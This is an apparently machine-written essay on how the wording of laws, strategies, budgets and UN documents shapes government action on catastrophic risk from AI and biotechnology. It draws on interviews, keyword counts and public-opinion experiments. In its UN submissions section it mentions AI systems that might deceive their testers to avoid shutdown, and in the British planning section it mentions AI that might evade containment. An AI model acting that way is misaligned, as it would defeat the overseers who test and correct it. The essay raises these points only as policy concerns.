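# How policy wording blocks or enables action on catastrophic risk from emerging technologies

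## Catastrophic risk and the official texts that govern it

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm humanity or civilisation worldwide. Nuclear war is the oldest man-made example. Two newer ones come from emerging technologies, whose capabilities and dangers are still developing. People could misuse artificial intelligence or lose control of it, and someone could use biotechnology to build a pathogen that spreads or kills more readily than any found in nature. Governments act on such risks through laws, strategies and budgets, which set out the dangers officials are responsible for, what they must do about them and what they may spend. How much the exact wording matters is an open question. A badly chosen term may keep governments from working on a danger, or it may only reflect the fact that nobody powerful wanted to act.

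### What counts as catastrophic

Nobody has settled how bad an event must be to qualify as a global catastrophe. *Averting Global Catastrophe*, an essay by Patrick and Evanoff for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares several proposed thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković thought that ten million deaths would surely count and ten thousand would not, and they left the range between vague. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, proposed a loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses the same figure. Patrick and Evanoff doubted that AIDS qualified, though it had killed about 35 million people when they wrote, which is more than three times the ten million threshold but a small fraction of 800 million.

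*On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* discusses the working definition from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The definition covers any biological agent, whether natural, deliberately released or escaped from a laboratory, that could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and companies together could not control. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Because the definition depends on the capacity to respond, the same virus might qualify in a world without vaccine factories but not in a world with many.

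Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it to include both human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, though many people use the phrase to mean only extinction. The paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why people wanted a separate term. A nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people would be a global catastrophe, but one that killed everyone would also prevent all future human history. Parfit thought that going from 99 to 100 per cent would be a far greater loss than going from peace to 99 per cent.

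Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the others, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably bad form, or reaches a good state and then permanently ruins it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains that the definition is this broad because a world dictatorship made permanent by technology might be about as bad as extinction. She has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for this. She also notes that philosophers dispute whether early extinction would be enormously bad. An official who takes "existential" to mean extinction and an academic who uses the broader definition can sign the same sentence and disagree about what it covers.

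"Emerging technology" is defined even more loosely. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, compared the definitions in twelve core studies and found no consensus. Their own definition has five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The uncertainty causes trouble for governments because the largest effects lie in the future and officials have to write rules before the evidence comes in. Rotolo and colleagues warn that the lack of clear concepts may itself hamper funding and regulation.

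AI and engineered pathogens fit all of these terms. A policy brief from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge lists engineered pandemics and harmful uses of AI, whether malicious or accidental, among the plausible global catastrophic risks. The US Congress put its own definitions into a 2022 statute, and RAND (2024) then assessed AI, severe pandemics and four other hazards for the Department of Homeland Security.

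### The texts and their force

Official texts differ in how binding they are and in how many people must agree to change them. The domestic entries below follow American practice.

| Text | Force | Who can change it | How easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binds the states that join; enforcement is often weak | The member states | With difficulty, often over many years |
| Statute | Binds agencies and, where it applies to them, the public | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Slowly; most bills fail |
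| Regulation | Binds as law, within the limits of the statute behind it | The agency that issued it | In months or years, usually after public comment |
| Executive order | Binds federal agencies if it rests on a valid presidential power | The sitting president; Congress, where it delegated the power | In a day, if the president wishes |
| Strategy | Usually no legal force; guides plans and budget requests | The administration in office | Easily |
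| Agency mandate | Sets what a public body must or may do | Whoever controls the text that contains it | As easily as that text |
| Appropriation | Gives legal authority to spend on stated purposes | Congress | In the yearly budget cycle |
| Committee report | No legal force of its own, though agencies generally comply | The appropriations committees | Yearly, while the committees draft it |

Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers several catastrophic hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, but that the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement. For example, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, can add new weapons by protocol, but the convention has no power to enforce their decisions. Adding a weapon is also hard. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, negotiations to add lethal autonomous weapons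 had produced no result, and the great powers had shown little interest in the talks.

An executive order is relatively quick to issue but easy to undo. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one order, on the notices that federal contractors must give their workers about union membership, from George H. W. Bush through reversals by Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Regulations are harder to reverse because the Administrative Procedure Act makes agencies follow set procedures before they act, and courts can review whether they did. The Supreme Court has held that the act does not give courts such direct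 review of the president's own actions.

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, so Congress decides whether a programme gets funds and on what terms, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Regular Appropriations Acts* (2021). By long custom, Congress makes this decision separately from the "authorisation" that sets policy, so a programme can exist in law for years without funding.

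The committee report that accompanies an appropriations bill is the least familiar text in the table and perhaps the most useful to someone who wants to insert a few words. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2023) describes how a subcommittee drafts the report, taking requests from members, agencies and outside groups. Legislators cannot amend the report directly on the floor, but they can override it by amending the bill. The report's instructions do not bind agencies as a statute does, unless the bill expressly gives them that status. Agencies mostly follow them anyway. *Appropriations Bills*, an earlier guide to the same practice, explains that agencies must return to the same committees every year to justify their budgets.

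### Four jobs for words

Words in these texts name a problem, set what a rule covers, assign a duty or release money. American drafters handle these four jobs separately. The 2026 drafting guide of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for members, has separate topics for findings and purposes, for "means" and "includes", for "shall" and "may", and for authorisations of appropriations. In a definition, "means" normally makes the list complete, while "includes" allows for things not listed. "Shall" creates a duty, and "may" gives permission.

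The Congressional Research Service explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation* that general statements of purpose usually cannot override the plain language of a bill's working provisions. A bill can therefore open with a warning about engineered pandemics without requiring anyone to act. Definitions have more force because they fix a term's meaning wherever they apply, even when that meaning differs from everyday usage. This makes it especially hard to specify what a law on AI covers, since AI, as Rhodes and Kemp point out, is a set of techniques rather than a single technology. They think governments could still regulate certain systems and uses, such as autonomous weapons or a machine with roughly human-level general abilities.

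A hypothetical health ministry official wants her country to prepare for an engineered pandemic, but the national health strategy covers "naturally occurring outbreaks". Her colleagues can fairly say that a laboratory-made virus is a matter for the defence ministry, though officials there regard disease as a health matter. At the next revision, she persuades the drafters to add "or engineered". The change gives her no new legal powers, but she can now put the subject on an agenda and have a junior colleague work on it one day a week.

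A public health act that grants powers only over a list of named diseases does not cover a pathogen that nobody has made yet. Ministers could add the pathogen after the first cases, but this would delay the response by days or weeks. Parliament could instead extend the act to any infectious agent, whatever its origin, that threatens serious harm, but supporters of that clause would have to answer lawyers who fear it would also cover a bad flu season. Even with the clause, nobody has to prepare if the act says only that the ministry "may" draw up plans, and a ministry short of staff could put this off. To require preparation, the act needs to say that a named office "shall" draw up a plan by a set date, so that an auditor can check whether the plan exists.

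A health official with a legal duty to write a plan still needs money from the Treasury to carry it out. A health security specialist whom Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* said that when health officials ask for "preparedness" money, Treasury officials ask what that means and what return it brings, because they have no standard definition of the word. The health official might do better with a priced list of respirators, laboratories that can sequence an unknown virus, and a vaccine production line kept ready between emergencies.

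### Public messaging and the substance of policy

Policy language, meaning the wording of official texts and the professional vocabulary around them, differs from the language governments or campaigners use with the public. A phrase may work well in one and badly in the other, so its success with voters is not evidence that it belongs in a mandate. Nathan and Hyams suggest that talk of "global catastrophic risk" may hinder advocates who want officials to fix a neglected problem, but help build the public awareness that larger political changes would need.

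Policy language also differs from the substance of a policy, which is who does what, to whom, and with what money. A ministry that renames its "biodefence" programme "health resilience" but keeps buying the same respirators has changed its language but not its policy. It could also change the policy under the old name, for example by halving the stockpile. But language and substance are this separate only for names. When a legislature replaces "may" with "shall", or removes a pathogen from a list, it also changes the policy, at least on paper, because the official's legal position changes on the day the new text takes effect.

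### The explanation from interests and power

Policy wording may have little effect of its own and may only record which interests won. On this rival account, governments neglect catastrophic risks because prevention costs money now and brings benefits, if any, after the next election, and because companies, armed forces and competing states want the technology. The CSER brief blames short-term politics and vested interests, but also bureaucracies that lack technical expertise and imagination.

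There is decent evidence for the rival account. Rhodes and Kemp write that lawyers could stretch the mandate of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecommunications, to cover many AI systems, but they think this is politically unlikely. Opponents have already resisted the ITU's attempts to take a larger role in internet governance. The wording might well permit action here, but the political support is missing. Climate policy also supports this account. Policymakers have a term for climate change and, as Nathan and Hyams observe, have long accepted that it is a problem, yet senior decision-makers still do not act decisively.

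Nathan and Hyams distinguish two kinds of failure. Some risks drop off the agenda almost by accident, because officials are overstretched and share no accepted concepts for discussing them, and better language might fix this. Other failures result from economic and military competition or the pressure of elections, and they expect language to help much less with these. The distinction seems sensible, but it rests on sixteen interviews from 2019 and 2020 with people in or near policymaking, who have professional reasons to believe that drafting matters. One of them described helping a congressional staffer change a small piece of language in a directive, which directed a significant sum to ethics research. But the staffer already agreed with him and the member of Congress did not much care about the issue, so the change met no opposition.

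The two explanations make different predictions. If wording itself affects what officials do, officials with the same interests should act differently under different texts, and an agency that wants to act should sometimes fail because its statute lacks the necessary words. If wording only records power, officials who want to act will find a phrase that lets them, new terms will follow shifts in political will, and rewording a text will not change budgets or behaviour. Much everyday evidence fits both explanations. Richards reports that agencies often argue over the precise wording of a draft executive order, commonly through at least three drafts. They may do so because the wording will bind them, or because they are fighting over turf and any settlement has to be written into the order.

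## What officials say about the words, and how audiences respond to them

People who draft, fund or lobby over official texts often have firm views about which words help and which do harm. Nathan and Hyams recorded some of these views in sixteen interviews. Their paper is a good source on how insiders talk about catastrophic risk, but much weaker evidence on whether the words make a difference. Counts of terms in UN documents and experiments on the public help show that.

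### How the interviews worked

Nathan and Hyams sought interviewees with some influence over AI or biotechnology policy. They interviewed civil servants who worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society groups. Not all of them worked directly on catastrophic threats. The researchers began with contacts they trusted and organisations they could approach directly, then used "snowballing", in which interviewees suggest others. This gave them access to some very senior people, but may also have favoured people who know one another and already find the subject interesting.

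Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers asked open questions about the person's work, the dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them, and what stood in the way. They then labelled the ideas in the transcripts with codes. They used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers revise the codes as they read instead of fixing a list in advance. One code, "GCR brand", covered remarks about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Nathan and Hyams grouped it with "policy concepts" under "language", put "language" under "policymaker norms", and used these to build a theme about the influence that individual policymakers can have.

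Other researchers could have grouped the same remarks differently. But Nathan and Hyams describe a topic guide with no question about vocabulary, so some interviewees probably raised it themselves, which is mild evidence that insiders worry about it.

### "Preparedness", "tail end risk" and the congressional aide

A UN policy lead on health security complained in an interview that Treasury officials have no standard definition of "preparedness". The policy lead thought that health and finance officials expected different things from the word, and that anyone seeking money should know their audience.

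A shared definition would probably help, but another interview suggests it would not be enough. A senior epidemiologist who had advised governments said that bodies such as Public Health England and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention find it very hard to get steady funding. They look after the health of whole populations, while decision-makers treat emergencies as unpredictable events outside normal business, so the agencies tend to lose out to competing demands. A treasury that understood exactly what preparedness meant could still prefer to spend the money on hospitals that voters use every week.

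Interviewees disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One had talked to decision-makers about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). This person said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that officials who work on risk mitigation would think it "too far out". The interviewee suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The "tail" of a probability distribution contains the rare and extreme outcomes, and people in finance and insurance already use the idea. British strategy has adopted similar substitutes. But a tail risk need not be global, so an official could take on "tail end risk mitigation" by planning for a once-in-500-years flood and never think about engineered pathogens.

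Another interviewee, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within three to five years people could use the original phrase, "global catastrophic and existential risk", with a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Several interviewees pointed to the influence of speeches and articles by famous policy figures, such as the 2018 essay on AI by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. If endorsements like his make a phrase acceptable, advocates who always use a safer one may be giving up the chance to make the original normal.

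Timing may matter too. An interviewee with high-level UN experience thought that people who master the language of a new issue early can shape how others discuss it later, but can rarely change much once political positions have hardened. The same person suspected that a short conversation with somebody who later ran a sovereign wealth fund might turn out to be the most influential act of a career, but said there would be no way of knowing. On this view, the choice of words for AI mattered more in 2019 than it does now that governments and companies have taken sides.

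A European Commission official said that senior politicians become more willing to decide on a technical subject when it is described as involving choices about values. Politicians tend to leave decisions to technical staff when those staff handle a subject. "Foresight" exercises, in which officials think through possible futures, can show that the technical approach already contains value choices, which senior politicians regard as their own business. The new description changes who feels responsible for the danger without making it look larger.

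The clearest example in the interviews of someone attributing funding to a phrase is a directive that a senior congressional aide changed to favour ethics research. Nathan and Hyams do not name the directive, the sum or the year, so nobody can check whether an agency spent the money or would have spent it anyway.

If the story is accurate, an argument about catastrophic risk persuaded the aide, and a change to an official text then directed the money. The new text may not have mentioned catastrophe at all. The case is therefore decent evidence that a few words in the right document can move funds, but it helps little in deciding what to call the risk. If anything, it is slight evidence against the idea that the subject itself frightens people in government, since the argument persuaded this aide.

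### Neglect, rivalry and public support

Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles and opportunities raised in the interviews into three levels, which they took from a study of climate policy by Rickards and colleagues. They listed policy language as both an obstacle and an opportunity at the institutional level.

| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | None new | Individual action; help for non-governmental organisations |
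| Institutions | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; neglect of the topic | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reforms |
| Society and the economy | Economic competition; strategic competition | None |

Language is an obstacle because policymakers share no widely accepted concepts for a small chance of an enormous disaster, and because the policy process is slow to adopt new ones. It is also an opportunity because people inside institutions can develop better concepts without first changing the balance of power between states. The inertia that delays new concepts also protects policies once they have staff and money. The UN health specialist thought that the International Health Regulations, the rules under which states report and respond to outbreaks, survived partly because people carry on with whatever is in front of them.

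One interview illustrates the almost accidental neglect that Nathan and Hyams expect better language to fix. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything but the next task. Busy people deal more readily with a risk described in familiar terms. Competing national interests are harder to address through language, because different wording would not change politicians' obligation to their own citizens. The UN health specialist pointed out that if Britain and the United States were producing something that everyone needed in a crisis, their politicians would have to serve those citizens first.

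For problems like this, Nathan and Hyams look to wider public support. The phrase "global catastrophic risk" might help to build that support, even if it puts off civil servants. They also see a case for keeping a general term inside government if officials need to compare, say, an engineered pandemic with an AI disaster. A ministry that files one under health resilience and the other under digital policy may never compare them. But a leading AI policymaker told Nathan and Hyams that it is hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms.

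This account is sensible, but the interviews support some parts better than others. They contain no direct evidence about the public, so the suggestion that the phrase might rouse voters is conjecture. It is also hard to tell accidental neglect from deliberate neglect. An official who calls global catastrophic risk "too far out" may dislike the phrase, or may think the danger is unlikely and be too polite to say so. In the second case, a milder name would make the advocate's meeting friendlier but would not secure funding.

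Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people chosen through contacts, so they cannot generalize to all policymakers, and they do not claim to. They quote one person who wanted to avoid the phrase and one who wanted to rehabilitate it, but readers cannot tell from the interviews what share of officials find it alarming. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject in politics, and some took place before most people had heard of Covid-19.

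### Risk terms in UN documents

If insiders avoid the language of existential risk, their documents should rarely use it. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, found 97 mentions of such risks in documents in the UN Digital Library, of which 67 (69 per cent) were about nuclear war. Other existential risks, and existential risk as a category, hardly appeared. They concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to dangers such as AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes, and urged member states to press for work on these like the existing work on nuclear war and asteroids.

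The terms were scarce, but the count doesn't explain why. Governments have argued about nuclear weapons at the UN since 1946 but had negotiated very little over AI by 2020, so delegates had far more chances to link nuclear war with human survival. Officials can also work on a danger for decades without calling it existential. States agreed on a convention against biological weapons in 1972, long before anyone wrote about "global catastrophic biological risks".

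The UN's vocabulary has since widened. In 2020, the year of Boyd and Wilson's count, the UN's Human Development Report carried a piece by the philosopher Toby Ord titled *Existential risks to humanity*. Ord then advised on a 2021 report by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that discussed existential risk (*Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*). In 2023 UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, and ISC, an international council of scientific bodies, produced a briefing note on "Hazards with Catastrophic or Existential Potential". National governments have used such terms too. Policy Horizons Canada, a foresight unit inside the Canadian government, produced *Global existential risks* in 2023, and the US Congress used "global catastrophic risk" in its 2022 statute.

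So the phrase does not scare every official, and parts of government have since come to accept the language that the former civil servant wanted to use with a general. But most of these examples come from units whose job is to think about unusual or distant dangers, and outside researchers had a hand in several of them. Ord was an academic, and CSER at Cambridge and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, worked with the UN's disaster office on its briefing note. A foresight unit risks little by publishing a paper on human extinction, but a finance ministry that adopts the same term may have to find money to address the risk. The UN health specialist's complaint was about finance officials.

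Use of the terms also remained patchy. Oxford researchers complained in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* that the UN's interim report on AI gave existential risk little direct attention and in places conspicuously left it out. According to *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, Covid-19, wildfires and the renewed danger of nuclear war made the public and the media more conscious of global catastrophic risk, though perhaps not of the term itself. The paper adds that national risk assessments have traditionally overlooked such risks.

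### The submissions to the UN's AI dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the organisers asked for written submissions before the first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to the UN's page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries attended. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a LessWrong essay, Charbel-Raphaël, who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, reported that only one of the 1,534 submissions mentioned "takeover", and inferred that almost nobody at the UN talks about existential risk from AI.

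The figure comes from CeSIA's search of its own copy of the submissions. The total number of submissions fits with a report by IT-Online, a South African technology site, that organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500. The search matched exact strings, so it would have missed "AI could take over". A reader of the essay thought this misleading and had the AI model Claude check every submission for concern about loss of control or similar dangers, however it was worded. It found 108 such submissions. Charbel-Raphaël replied that loss of control is not the same as existential risk. With another model's help, he reviewed 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had tagged as about AI pursuing its own goals, and judged that about nine discussed extinction, human disempowerment or something equally final.

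| Subject of the search | Submissions | Share of 1,534 |
|---|---|---|
| The string "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Loss of control or similar, in any wording | 108 | 7% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| The string "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| The string "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| Plainly existential danger, in any wording | about 9 | 0.6% |
| The string "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

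Judging by the bottom row alone, concern about losing control of AI would seem a hundred times rarer than it does in the second row. The comparison with "cyber" is also a little unfair, because that string appears inside "cybersecurity", "cybercrime" and "cyberbullying", while "takeover" is one narrow word for one scenario. One of the passages Claude picked out, from the African Union, is about AI systems that might deceive their testers to avoid shutdown. That is a classic loss-of-control worry, but a search for "takeover" would not find it. Even by the generous count, 93 per cent of submissions don't raise the concern, so a weaker form of Charbel-Raphaël's main point still holds.

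A keyword search can also produce false positives. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". A search for "existential threat" would count this as a mention, though Bryson was telling the UN to leave the subject alone.

Officials did not write most of the submissions. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that civil society sent more submissions than any other type of participant, and that more than half of them came from Asia and Africa. Some of these groups know the vocabulary of catastrophic risk well but want the UN to concentrate on something else. In a joint submission, a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative asked the dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority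 to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (CCG and GNI, 2026). Better terminology would not change their minds, because they disagree about priorities.

Charbel-Raphaël also discusses the American policy writer Dean Ball, who said after an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI. According to Ball, they hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. This complaint differs from the one in Nathan and Hyams's interviews. People might get used to a phrase that frightens them, but they could become less receptive to one they associate with American ambitions the more Americans repeat it.

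Advocates sometimes avoid naming risks for tactical reasons. Charbel-Raphaël describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that senior officials would reject the whole submission if it mentioned a danger they doubted. CeSIA argued for naming the risks and, after two weeks of hesitation, refused to sign. The episode shows that some advocates believe these words put officials off, but not that they are right. Leaving the words out also makes the belief hard to test, because it gives officials no chance to react to them.

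The UN used stronger language with the public than in its account of what delegates agreed. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) opened with the question of whether AI could benefit everyone without "catastrophic harm". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, ODET, lists the four areas where the meeting's co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, human rights (with particular mention of children), and international cooperation. None of them mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. The co-chairs may have avoided the terms, but they were looking for common ground among 163 countries, and quite possibly there was none on this subject.

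The terms can be used in at least some parts of the UN. According to *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, the Security Council has taken up the danger of losing control of AI, at France's prompting, as a question that bears on peace between countries. France raised the subject in words that fitted the Council's business.

### Experiments and surveys on the public

Officials and campaigners who talk about extinction may worry that the subject will draw attention away from present harms such as biased software or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

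Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant either five news headlines with short opening texts or no headlines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone across the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

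The existential headlines modestly raised how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harms, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. All groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

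This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of worry simply displaces the other in people's minds. It is less useful to a minister, because a person can rate two dangers highly at once, while a ministry that assigns ten staff to one danger cannot also assign them to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also varied whole stories instead of names. To isolate the effect of a label, a researcher would have to give people the same proposal, such as a plan to screen synthetic DNA orders, and call it "existential risk reduction" for half of them and "health security" for the rest. Testing what Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said would require running that experiment on officials with budgets.

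People can also believe that a risk is real without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which themes had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This goes against the suggestion that catastrophic language might mobilise the public even if it repels insiders.

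Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this result: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but they rest largely on older research on other subjects, not on findings about AI. The researchers also raise a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They answer that audiences knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, the problem with AI extinction is the lack of a precedent, which a different name would not supply.

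The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, and the result supports the strategy they recommend. But they do take extinction seriously, and their result is unwelcome to other campaigners. It is also compatible with the Hoes and Gilardi experiments, because headlines can make people rate a danger somewhat higher without making them sign up for a campaign. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but people rank AI low among national and global problems.

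They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and so create political demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This goes further than replacing "global catastrophic risk" with "tail end risk mitigation", because it changes the subject as well as the name. Voters who demand protection for children may get only that. Charbel-Raphaël notes that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda of a recent G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control. A rule on chatbots for teenagers could lead to inspections that later prove useful for other dangers, but somebody would have to write those inspections into the rule.

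The language of catastrophe does not seem to offend the public. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealand adults, weighted to match the population. In the survey, 66 per cent wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophic risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60 per cent supported a dedicated commission or agency to monitor them. Between 8 and 15 per cent were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Views differed little between left and right. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support.

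The survey did not compare different wordings, so the same people might have liked "national resilience" even more. It also measured approval, which requires no action from respondents. When Kerr and colleagues published the results, New Zealand still had no national strategy for these risks, and its farms relied on imported fuel to produce food.

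## Describing catastrophic risk in terms governments already use

Reframing means describing a risk in terms that an institution already recognises as its responsibility. An advocate who wants a government to prepare for engineered pandemics can drop the words "existential risk" and talk to emergency planners about resilience, to the finance ministry about value for money, or to the defence ministry about national security. These offices have staff, methods and budgets, but their rules about what counts as a problem can exclude the extreme cases that worried the advocate.

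### The argument for reframing

The argument has three premises: officials act on problems they already have terms for, "existential risk" is not one of those terms, and one of the terms they do use can describe the risk without losing what matters about it.

British practice gives some support to the claim that officials act on dangers they already have terms for. The government keeps a classified list of serious dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), a record of a debate that June, each risk on the list has a lead department that must make sure somebody plans for it. No one is automatically responsible for a danger that is not on the list.

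Governments usually learn about risks from events that have already happened. Officials added "digital resilience failure" to the latest edition of the register after a worldwide IT outage in July 2024, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). But nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so a risk of that kind has to be listed before it happens, on the basis of descriptions and arguments rather than experience.

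The claim that "existential risk" lies outside official vocabulary is weaker now than it was in 2020. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, noted that such language was spreading in political speech and policy papers, and that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed existential risks with leaders of the AI industry. In July 2026 the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared the catastrophic risks of AI to nuclear weapons and called for regulation to prevent an "AI Hiroshima", according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The interviewees who disliked the catastrophic label were speaking several years earlier. But a minister's statement need not give civil servants any new task, and the claim holds up better for working documents, in which British officials sort dangers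 into "acute" and "chronic" and score the acute ones from "minor" to "catastrophic".

The hardest assumption to defend is that an existing term can describe the whole risk. Official terms come with definitions, scoring rules and time limits, and a danger has to fit them before anyone will work on it. Advocates can answer that they can borrow a familiar term and write the extreme case into its definition, as a group of British researchers did in 2021.

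### "Extreme risks" and resilience planning

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) gave the British government a plan for dealing with "extreme risks". Mercer and Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and both had worked in government. The introduction describes "threats to humanity" that began with the atomic bomb, then renames them "extreme risks". A box defines the term to cover global catastrophic and existential risks, including human extinction, but a reader who skimmed the recommendations would find a fairly ordinary report on national resilience.

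They also wrote it rather like a spending bid. They rated each policy area by how much attention it already received, with amber for AI and amber to red for biosecurity. They also costed many of their proposals, so a Treasury official could see what the money was for, even if they refused it. Bringing AI experts into government would cost £1.5 million a year, and a new risk management system £8.3 million a year. They compared these sums with the cost of Covid-19 to Britain, which was more than £300 billion in 2020 alone.

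A House of Lords committee on risk planning was already using the term "extreme risk" and asked witnesses what they understood it to mean. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues replied on behalf of CSER that they used it for global catastrophic and existential risks. They advised the committee to look at which critical system a threat damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to stop it. In a pandemic, these might be the human body, transport networks and late detection. Emergency planners already think about failing systems, so they can use this scheme without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

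Ord was blunter in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*. Although he used the milder label of extreme risks, he gave the same committee the most alarming version of his view, that these risks, including an unaligned artificial general intelligence, brought roughly a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's February 2022 paper *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Mercer and the Centre's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted the government's existing commitments and presented their requests for the planned strategy as ways to keep them. The government had promised to build resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events", and its National AI Strategy had committed it to taking the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. The three wanted the National Security Risk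 Assessment (NSRA) to look well beyond two years, a chief risk officer to hold departments to account, and an independent institute to check everyone's work.

The 2023 briefing note from the UN's disaster risk office and ISC kept the word "existential" but attached it to "hazard", a basic term in disaster planning. Disaster officials may have no idea what to do about an existential risk, but they know how to assess the ways damage from a hazard, such as an outbreak or an eruption, might spread. AI fits this approach less well because an advanced AI system, unlike a volcano, might change its behaviour when people try to contain it.

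### What British officials took up

Later British documents contain a good deal of what these researchers wanted, though seldom in their words.

| What the researchers asked for | The position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| An NSRA that looks well beyond two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, still two for malicious acts |
| More attention to extreme risks | "Catastrophic risks" is an official category, and the Cabinet Office's crisis manual sets out its leading role in them |
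| More attention to longer-term dangers | A separate analysis covers 26 "chronic" risks, including AI and engineering biology |
| One office to hold departments to account | Lead departments still own individual risks |

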